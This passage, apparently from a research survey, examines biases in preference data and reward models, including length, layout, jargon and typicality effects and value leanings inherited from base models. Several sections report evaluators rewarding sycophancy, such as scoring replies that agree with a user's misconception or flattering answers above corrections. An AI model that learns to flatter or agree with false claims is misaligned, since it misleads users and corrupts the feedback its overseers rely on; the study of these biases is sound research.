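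These figures do not establish that the feature caused the choice. *UNMASK* (2026) describes another automatic search, which looked for surface patterns that separate chosen from rejected answers. In one set of mathematical answers, those containing the phrase "let me help you solve" had about 23 times the odds of being chosen. The phrase cannot make a solution more correct, and it may not have swayed anyone. It could be a habit of a model that is better at mathematics. Movva and colleagues point out that an evaluator can learn a feature whether or not it swayed the annotators. An annotation artifact can therefore arise without biased annotators, if a feature happens to be more common in the chosen answers.

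Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, found that preference models built on automatically discovered features were about as accurate and robust as those built on features designed by experts. But for one subset, *UNMASK*'s automatic search found no pattern that separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which could mean either that no pattern existed or that the search could not express it.

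### Confident wording and hidden errors

A confident tone could mislead annotators more seriously than layout if it made false statements harder to notice. Movva and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) among earlier studies of overconfidence in preference data. In their own analysis, HH-RLHF annotators disliked expressions of uncertainty and Reddit users liked unqualified answers, but PRISM annotators disliked definitive opinions on contested subjects. The analysis excluded most questions with a correct answer, so it cannot show whether the confident answers were wrong.

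Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each pair of replies, five crowd workers without internet access chose between one that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that convincingly agreed. The workers tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false.

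The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so they had no reason to feel flattered. The experiment tests whether non-experts can recognize a persuasive falsehood, and on difficult subjects they often could not. It probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary data, because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 versions of each agreeing reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so the falsehoods were unusually well written.

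They gave the same pairs to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained on a mix of human and AI judgments. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the reply that agreed with the user higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reply that agreed scored higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy because the two replies also differed in how much they explained.

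### Familiar wording

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to find it more believable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this produces a typicality bias in preference data. They assume that the reward implied by human judgments has the following form:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of answer y to question x, and ε is noise. The middle term represents familiarity using π_ref(y | x), the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns to the answer. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of writing, so it gives conventional text a high probability. If α is above zero, annotators favour the more conventional of two equally useful answers.

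To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues had to hold usefulness fixed. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating. If correctness is a fair measure of usefulness, r_true cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The noise term also cancels, because it depends only on the question:

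r(x, A) − r(x, B) = α × [log π_ref(A | x) − log π_ref(B | x)]

The coefficient α measures how strongly differences in typicality, meaning log-probability per token, predicted differences in helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a coefficient of 0.57 means an answer one unit higher in typicality wins 64% of the time instead of 50%.

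The estimate of α probably includes more than familiarity. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model is likely to give awkward prose a low probability, so part of α may reflect a sensible preference for good writing. But the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one base model, because a second one gave a similar result.

Zhang and colleagues also derive how this bias affects a policy trained with such a reward. Training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model. If α equals β, an answer that was twice as likely as another equally useful one becomes four times as likely. The effect would be worst for jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers, because the policy would keep giving the most conventional one.

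In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) dispute the belief that language models inevitably give repetitive output. They fine-tuned four models on human survey responses. With enough data, the variety of the models' responses came close to that of the human responses. But the models learned to imitate human answers rather than to win human approval, and the researchers accept that distortions from preference training persist however much preference data a developer collects.

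The bias also complicates the comparison with generalist judges, which may favour text they find predictable. If annotators do the same, fine-tuning on their labels will not remove this preference from an evaluator, and testing how often the evaluator agrees with people will partly hide it.

### The annotator's circumstances

Labels can also vary for reasons unrelated to either answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same greeting and suitable reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. No plausible preference explains those scores, so the paper classes them as a non-attitude, a response from someone with no real opinion. It distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, where several legitimate criteria could support different ratings, and from confusion about the task. Random ratings like these add noise that will average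 out with more labels.

A shared change in the annotators' condition would not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distress could change what annotators reward. They let the score of an answer depend on the annotator's state s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(x, A | s) − r(x, B | s))

The reward model learns from annotators' choices averaged over the states they were in when they labelled the data, such as rested or strained. Suppose that rested annotators choose the more reassuring of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and strained annotators choose it 70% of the time (these figures are invented). If strained annotators supply 30% of the labels, the reassuring answer is chosen 56% of the time overall. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the 56% estimate more precise but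 would not move it towards 50%. Checking whether annotators agree would not catch the problem either, because people working under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, including predictions, an audit protocol and a pilot study, but they report no results from real preference data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is less evidence about people who rank ordinary answers.

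There is better experimental evidence that expectations sway ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models and to a description that presented it accurately, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present. The description had no effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's actual capability. Changes in people's impressions were linked to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but not significantly to how well they had done.

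Morabito and colleagues extend this conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. This goes further than their measurements, because their participants rated a single model they had read about. In a blind comparison, the annotator doesn't know which model wrote which answer, so a general expectation about AI should affect both answers about equally. Expectations could still influence the choice if the annotator recognises a model by its style.

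### Telling a bias from a legitimate preference

Many of these cues accompany real merits. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* observes that people usually prefer detailed and comprehensive answers, which need more words. Disliking uncertainty can also be reasonable when the user asked a simple question and the model replied with another question. Movva and colleagues warn that an evaluator trained on such choices may learn to penalise all uncertainty, including the kind that a careful answer needs.

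Annotators do not always prefer longer answers. In one subset meant to be length-neutral, *UNMASK* found that a much longer answer had about twice the odds of being rejected. Simply rewarding length would make an evaluator wrong on that subset, although simply penalising it would make the evaluator wrong on most chat data.

A regression can narrow down the explanations, but it controls only for what the researcher has measured. Movva and colleagues controlled for word count, so length alone does not explain their figure for headings and lists, but better organisation still could. Zhang and colleagues matched pairs of answers on a quality rating, which has a similar limit because the answers may differ in some aspect of quality that the rating leaves out.

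Counterfactual pairs give a cleaner comparison. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses them to test reward models, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and looks for the sources of the biases in the models' training data. Showing such pairs to people would measure label bias directly. If annotators chose the padded version more than half the time, extra information could not be the reason. Few researchers have done this on a useful scale. Soumik's comparison of markdown with plain prose, for example, had two readers and 30 pairs.

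Changing the question while keeping the answers fixed would test whether a preference depends on the task. An annotator might reasonably choose the long answer about boiling an egg if the user wanted to learn about kitchen timing. If the annotator still chose it when the user asked for one sentence, length would have outweighed the instruction. Pairs with a known correct answer serve the same purpose for factual claims, as in the experiment on misconceptions. To test the effect of an annotator's condition, researchers could assign workloads or breaks at random and have everyone label the same pairs.

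Even a perfect experiment may not identify a correct choice in matters of taste. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that gives each answer the same score for all users would favour bullet points. It would be wrong about layout for those annotators, no matter how accurately it had learned the majority's preference.

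## How training on preferences can strengthen a weak cue

An evaluator can learn its annotators' habits accurately and still apply them more strictly than the annotators do. People who slightly prefer long answers still choose a short one fairly often. A model that has learned the same preference may always choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers.

### From 60% of labels to every verdict

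Suppose that annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time (an invented figure). A very simple reward model gives both answers the same score for quality and adds a bonus, w, to the longer one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer answer then wins with probability σ(w), and the average loss over the labels is:

loss(w) = −0.6 log σ(w) − 0.4 log σ(−w)

The slope of this loss is σ(w) − 0.6. Training therefore raises the bonus while the predicted probability is below 0.6 and lowers it while the probability is above 0.6. It settles where the two are equal:

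σ(w) = 0.6, so w = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The model now predicts that the longer answer will win 60% of the time, which matches the annotators' choices. But many uses of an evaluator need only a winner. A leaderboard counts wins, and a developer building a dataset keeps the higher-scoring answer. The longer answer scores 0.405 higher, so it wins all 100 such pairs. Label bias is still 10 points, but evaluator deviation in the verdicts is 40 points, which puts the evaluator 50 points from a grader that ignores length.

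Measuring accuracy against the annotators' choices would not expose the problem. An evaluator that always picks the longer answer matches 60% of those choices. One that picks the longer answer at random 60% of the time would favor length as often as the annotators do, but it would match only 52% of their individual choices (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who selects evaluators by accuracy will therefore prefer the one that always picks the longer answer.

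The bonus changes the winner only in close contests. Suppose annotators would choose the shorter answer 58% of the time if the lengths were equal. Its advantage is then 0.323 on the score scale, less than the longer answer's bonus of 0.405, so the longer answer wins. If annotators would instead choose the shorter answer 75% of the time, its advantage is 1.099, and it still wins with a probability of 67%. Training therefore strengthens the cue most on counterfactual pairs, which differ in little besides the cue, and less on a natural mix of answers.

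Neither noisy labels nor additional labels remove the rule. If 30% of the labels in the example flip at random, the longer answer's share falls from 60% to 54% and the bonus from 0.405 to 0.160, but the longer answer still always wins. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found a similar pattern in real training. The study flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four models on each. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, but few verdicts reversed.

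More labels mainly make it more certain which kind of answer the learned rule will favor. If people prefer the longer of two equally good answers 53% of the time, training on 1,100 such pairs produces a bonus for length in about 98 of 100 training sets. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) assumes unlimited data and model size, and in its analysis the bias in the labels still carries over into the reward, where policy training can increase it further.

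### When a cue stands in for quality

In the example so far, the predicted probability was right and only the verdicts were too strict. The probability can also be wrong if the model uses length as a substitute for something it can't assess well.

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 75% of the time in the training data, partly because longer answers are often better and partly because annotators slightly prefer length. A model that cannot recognise quality will learn the whole preference as a bonus for length, equal to ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10. When an answer is padded without being improved, annotators choose it only 60% of the time, but the model still gives it a 75% chance. Reporting probabilities instead of winners would fix the overly strict verdicts in the earlier example, but correcting this error requires training examples in which longer answers are not better.

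### An audit of five features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests whether real evaluators favour such cues more than people do. It covers length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, reasoning that these call for specific answers.

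They made the counterfactual pairs with *RATE*, a method that rewrites each answer twice. OpenAI's GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, for instance by making it longer, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other, not with the original. If rewriting introduces other changes, such as smoother grammar, both versions should contain them, so they should not affect the comparison.

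Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because those required specialist knowledge. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. All four had trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data that Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe in *Skywork-Reward* (2024). Three generalist judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose between the answers.

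| Feature added to the answer | Reward models chose it | Human majority chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The researchers also measured how the difference in each feature between the answers correlated with which answer was chosen. On a scale from −1 to +1, the correlation averaged +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to favour the features, while people mildly avoided them overall.

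The disagreement rate combines systematic bias with other errors. Reward models and people chose flattering answers about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, so they often chose flattery in different pairs. For jargon, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, while independent verdicts with the rates in the table would disagree on about 49%. The models preferred jargon more than people did on average, and they were also no better than chance at predicting where people would accept it.

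Some of the disagreement comes from the human judgments. Agreement among the three judges, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery. Three people tossing coins between two answers would average 75%. The judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the level expected by chance, but their votes on these two features were clearly divided. An evaluator could not have matched such majorities closely, however it treated length or flattery. The human preference for shorter answers is still unlikely to be due to chance, since the majority chose the longer answer in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority (33.7%).

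The rewriting did not always isolate one feature either. In the paper's example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long version adds jogging and cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a reference to cortisol, so it also contains more information and more technical language. In the example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of short labelled items, while the specific one is in paragraphs. Reward models strongly favour structure, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness could be due to that layout.

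### Comparing the models with their training labels

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 training pairs from Skywork. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. The paper concludes that reward models may turn mild imbalances like these into exaggerated preferences.

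Structure fits the arithmetic of the worked example best. If the structured and unstructured answers were otherwise equal, labels that favored structure 65.5% of the time would give it a bonus of 0.64, and a model that reported only the winner would choose the structured answer every time. The models actually chose it 89.5% of the time, which is between the label rate and 100%, as expected if some pairs also differ in quality. But the human judges chose structured answers about as often, so the models strengthened the cue relative to the labels while showing hardly any bias relative to people given the same pairs. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs, which could explain why people's preference for structure was also stronger in this test than in the training labels.

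The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human judges and 54.4% in the training labels. Because the models' rate was below the labels' rate, these results don't show that training strengthened the imbalance. More likely, technical terms in ordinary answers often accompany expert content, so the labels rewarded the content and the models learned to favor the terms. The models often didn't penalize jargon that GPT-4o had added for its own sake, though people did.

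Length and vagueness are harder to trace to the labels. Both correlated with the training labels about as they did with the human judgments on the rewritten pairs, and those judgments went against both features. The labels therefore show no obvious preference for length that training could have strengthened, though part of the data could still contain one. Skywork includes 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that pairs good answers with polished but faulty ones to counter biases such as the preference for length. These pairs could offset an opposite tendency elsewhere in the collection, and an average over 2,500 examples would hide both.

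The generalist judges are another reason to doubt that the labels were the only cause. These judges had no training on Skywork, but their verdicts also departed from human preferences, most of all on length and vagueness. They chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were much closer to the human rate, so the evaluators trained on preferences were less biased on flattery. But the judges and reward models also differ in size, age and earlier training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

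The reward models were built from models that had already been trained. Liu and colleagues built the 8-billion and 27-billion-parameter models from chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. The 3-billion-parameter model may also have been trained on another preference dataset. According to Hugging Face's *GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft* page, a larger model in the same series is an existing reward model that was trained further on Skywork. The model from which the 3-billion-parameter version was apparently built was trained on a separate collection called preference_700K, according to Hugging Face. Liu and colleagues attribute more than half of the labels in that collection to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A preference in the finished model could therefore predate its training on Skywork.

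### How much of Skywork people labelled

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* refers to the chosen answers in Skywork as human choices, but people labelled only a small part of the collection. Liu and colleagues list the source of the labels in the original release:

| Part of Skywork | Pairs | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, an earlier reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
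| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | People, according to Liu and colleagues |

The entry for WildGuardMix, a dataset about harmful requests, appears to be wrong for the part that Skywork uses. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildGuard* that people annotated the test set, while GPT-4 labelled the model-written answers in the training set. People checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% of its labels for harmful answers and 95% of its labels for refusals. Liu and colleagues used the training set and applied a rule that made the refusal the chosen answer for harmful requests and the compliant answer the chosen one for harmless requests, so no one had to compare the two answers.

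Only the HelpSteer2 pairs have human labels. People rated the answers for helpfulness and other qualities, and Liu and colleagues made the more helpful answer in each pair the chosen one. The four reward models were trained on a later release of about 77,000 pairs, from which Liu and colleagues had removed questions that overlapped with a benchmark. About 9% of that release comes from HelpSteer2. If the 2,500 pairs in the audit were representative, only about 235 had human labels. The 65.5% figure for structure therefore mostly reflects other models' judgments. It may also reflect the subject matter, since half of the Magpie pairs are math questions, where a solution in numbered steps can be easier to follow.

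Labels from an evaluator can be more one-sided than the human choices behind them. ArmoRM scored five answers to each Magpie question, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected answers. If ArmoRM had the bonus of 0.405 from the worked example, it would always rank the longest of five equally good answers first and the shortest last. The original annotators chose the longer answer 60% of the time, but the new labels would favour it 100% of the time. The formula for the next model's bonus, ln(1 / 0), has no finite value, so the bonus would keep increasing for as long as training continued.

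This calculation does not show that ArmoRM favours length, but Liu and colleagues found signs of another bias in its scores. ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter versions. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted a small amount from the smaller model's scores when selecting pairs. This changed which pairs entered Skywork but not which answer in a pair counted as better.

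The models that write the answers can also introduce a bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how typical an answer is of one language model compared with a panel of others. Every reward model tested gave scores that had a weak but statistically significant correlation with this measure. The model families involved, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, supply many of the answers in widely used preference datasets, so a reward model could learn to treat their styles as signs of quality.

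A cleaner test would compare one model before and after training on Skywork, ideally alongside a second copy trained on a version of the dataset in which each feature is equally common among chosen and rejected answers. In a related experiment in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, adding training pairs that penalised a feature made the reward models favour it less. Labels can therefore change these preferences, but the preferences may still have come from a source other than the labels.

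## What a fine-tuned evaluator keeps from its base model

A reward model's preferences can come from the language model it started as, as well as from its training labels. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, point out that only the reward head, the small layer that outputs the score, starts with random weights. The head has a few thousand weights, while the model's billions of other weights carry over from earlier training on far more text than any preference dataset contains.

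Preference training normally adjusts those inherited weights as well. Yang and colleagues instead froze them and trained only a scoring layer on 400,000 pairs. The resulting evaluator matched held-out preferences 63.8% of the time, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training. The inherited features alone therefore don't predict preferences well, but training starts from them, and some of what they contain may remain afterward.

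### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* to compare the values reflected in different reward models. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary, which includes word fragments, emoji and pieces of code, has about 256,000 tokens in models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3. Sorting the scores ranks every one-token answer, so the result does not depend on which answers a researcher thought to test.

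Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked words differently. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, while the one built on Llama ranked three spellings of "freedom" in the top three places and "LOVE" fourth.

To check whether this was a quirk of two models, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They wrote 54 prompts, half about the best or greatest thing and half about the worst, and compared how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list contained agency words such as "success" and "capability", which concern individual goals, and the other contained communion words such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

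On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks follow a normal distribution, a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for identical groups.

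On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever", and Gemma-based models did the same with agency words. This suggests that the models were not simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question. A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, gave mixed results. Gemma-based models favoured words about care on positive prompts and marked them down on negative ones, as expected if the families differ in values. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the families went the same way on both kinds of prompt, so it may reflect a preference for the words themselves rather than for what they stand for.

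The preferences are also relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Besides their base, these ten models differ in size and in the datasets and methods their developers used. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. The comparison therefore shows that the families differ but can't establish the cause.

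### The same gap before preference training

If the difference came from the base models, it should appear in them before anyone adds a reward head. A language model has no reward score, but it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared the log-probabilities of 82 nouns from the two lists. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and on negative prompts the pattern reversed. The difference appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to act as assistants, and in the pretrained versions, which have only learned to predict text. It therefore cannot come only from the annotators who helped shape the assistants.

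Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. When developers train a policy with a reward and a penalty for straying from its starting point, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Working backwards from any two models gives the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

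r(x, y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)]

π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that models 1 and 2 give answer y to question x, and β is the strength of the penalty. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to x, so it does not affect their ranking. An answer has a high implicit reward if model 2 is much more likely to give it than model 1 is. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 2% of the time and Llama 20%, while Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 30% (invented figures). The log ratio is +2.30 for "Freedom" and −0.69 for "Love", so a reward that turned Gemma into Llama would be higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

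The raw ratio has a practical flaw. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log ratio of +13.8, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability under model 1 and q the probability under model 2. In the invented example, "Freedom" now scores +0.25 and "Love" −0.31, while the meaningless token scores almost nothing. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Comparing the copy with the original, the measure placed all ten at the top.

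With Gemma 2 2B as model 1 and Llama 3.2 3B as model 2, "Freedom" scored highest among the 85,517 shared tokens. "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. The researchers then paired every Gemma 2 model with each of seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pairings are not independent, since they reuse the same ten models and one question, but they make it unlikely that the difference is confined to small models.

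### Training both bases on the same data

Christian and colleagues tested how much of this gap preference training removes. They trained pairs of reward models, one from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and the other from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both models in a pair. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons in Skywork. Other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons in Unified Feedback, a much larger collection. Each model went through its data twice, and the researchers repeated the token search on copies saved every 1,000 training steps.

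In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed until the fourth. At 16 comparisons per step, the model had trained on about 64,000 comparisons by then, less than one full pass through the data. The rest of the training, including the whole second pass, did not narrow the remaining gap.

Both models contributed to the early narrowing. Between the first and last copies, the Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

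The amount of data mattered more than its source. Runs with more comparisons ended with a smaller gap, and Christian and colleagues conclude that roughly 100,000 or more were necessary to mitigate it. Skywork has fewer than that. The threshold comes from two small base models and a single question, so it is not a general recommendation. The runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and this may preserve more of the base model than full training.

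For these two bases, preference data reduced a bias that came from pretraining. The two evaluators differed less than they would have if each had fully kept its base model's leanings. The experiment does not show that human choices in particular have this effect, because people labelled only about 9% of Skywork. It also did not test the base models as prompted judges.

### Where more data did not close the gap

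The result did not hold for every base model. Christian and colleagues repeated the runs with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and those reward models favoured communion even more strongly than the ones built on Gemma. On Skywork, the gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow and may have widened. On Unified Feedback, it remained after 106,000 comparisons. A developer who had tested only Llama and Gemma would have expected that much data to close it.

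A large gap also remained between two reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, followed by Skywork. These belong to the series that produced the "LOVE" and "freedom" rankings, and their training differs from the standard recipe. Yang and colleagues keep the part of the model that generates text and train it alongside the reward head:

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

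The weight α determines how strongly training preserves the model's ability to write, which is meant to stop the randomly initialized reward head from distorting useful features early in training. With 400,000 comparisons, one version raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data. But preserving inherited features could also preserve inherited values. Christian and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not tested it, and the models also differ from theirs in the data used.

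Similar experiments on policies also found a lasting influence from the base model. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models on either HH-RLHF, whose labels come from people, or UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a model. They then asked each policy what a speaker would say about things such as a friend's disappointing cake, and used its choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

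The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. HH-RLHF moved both base models towards kindness compared with UltraFeedback, so the labels had an effect. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with either dataset and either training algorithm, and the two did not converge. Each run made only one pass through the preference data, which may have given them less time to converge.

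### Ability carries over too

Base models also pass on skills, which can make one reward model more accurate than another without making it less biased. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models on the same preference data in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Replacing a Llama model with the best alternative in its size group raised performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3% to 14%. Earlier training also affected the score, with a reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scoring 72.9 and one built on a version first trained on example answers scoring 84.2.

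The advantage can be specific to a subject. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6% on mathematics, while one built on a Llama model ten times the size, with the same training data, scored 69.9%. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, so the Qwen-based evaluator probably inherited relevant knowledge. The Llama-based model's extra mistakes would then reflect a lack of that knowledge rather than biased judgment.

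It is hard to tell whether a bias such as agreeing with the user is inherited from the base model or depends on how capable that model is. *One Bias After Another* tested three reward models from the same training pipeline on questions they could answer correctly, after adding a user's incorrect suggestion. The model built on Llama 3.1 8B favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time, the one built on Qwen3 8B 24%, and the one built on the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B 43%. Size within the Qwen family made a larger difference than the choice between the two 8B bases, possibly because a more capable base learns more from the same labels.

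The effect of word frequency on reward models' scores may also come from pretraining. Christian et al. (2025) found that all ten reward models gave common English words higher scores when the question was about the "best" thing ever. Part of this was due to common words being more positive. After they controlled for that, the effect remained significant in only two models for the "best" question, but in eight for the "worst" question. Annotators' own bias toward typical text could also have contributed.

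### How far the word rankings generalise

Evaluators normally compare whole answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" may not affect which of two recipes they prefer. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring sequences of several words and found similar themes, but many of the sequences were ungrammatical and no policy would write them. The training runs tracked only agency and communion, and other values may need more or less data. Christian and colleagues also did not train a policy with their reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is inferred from the top-ranked words.

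A gap between two bases also does not identify which evaluator is biased. If both learned from the same labels, subtracting one from the other removes the annotators from the calculation:

evaluator 1 − evaluator 2 = (evaluator 1 − annotators) − (evaluator 2 − annotators)

Suppose a Llama-based evaluator picks an answer about independence over an equally good one about friendship 60% of the time, and a Gemma-based evaluator does so 50% of the time (invented figures). The whole gap is the Llama-based evaluator's deviation from the annotators if they would pick that answer 50% of the time, and the Gemma-based evaluator's if they would pick it 60% of the time. The gap doesn't measure bias in the labels, so two evaluators could agree perfectly after training and still share every fault in the labels they were trained on.

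The labels may also contain little information about choices between values such as love and freedom. Few people who compare chatbot answers are making that kind of choice, and where the labels don't cover it, the evaluator keeps the base model's tendency. The evaluator could therefore still differ from the annotators on these values, even if training had reproduced their recorded choices accurately.

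Reward models can resemble one another more than they resemble a large group of people. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models with rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts. A model and the users put two random items in the same order about 65% of the time, while two different models did so about 78% of the time. The users ranked "Universe" first, but the models placed it 320th on average, and five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first. The users were volunteers who saw pictures with the items, so their ranking is not a standard for human values in general. Even so, the comparison shows that making models from two different bases more alike would not necessarily bring either one closer to human judgment.

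## Direct comparisons of generalist and fine-tuned evaluators

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about which kind of evaluator is less biased, but they measured different biases, and their evaluators differed in much more than fine-tuning. In one, GPT-4 with only a prompt was far better at rejecting polished but wrong answers than judges fine-tuned for grading. In the other, an evaluator that Google fine-tuned on millions of human judgments had less than half of GPT-4's average bias.

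### Two results that seem to conflict

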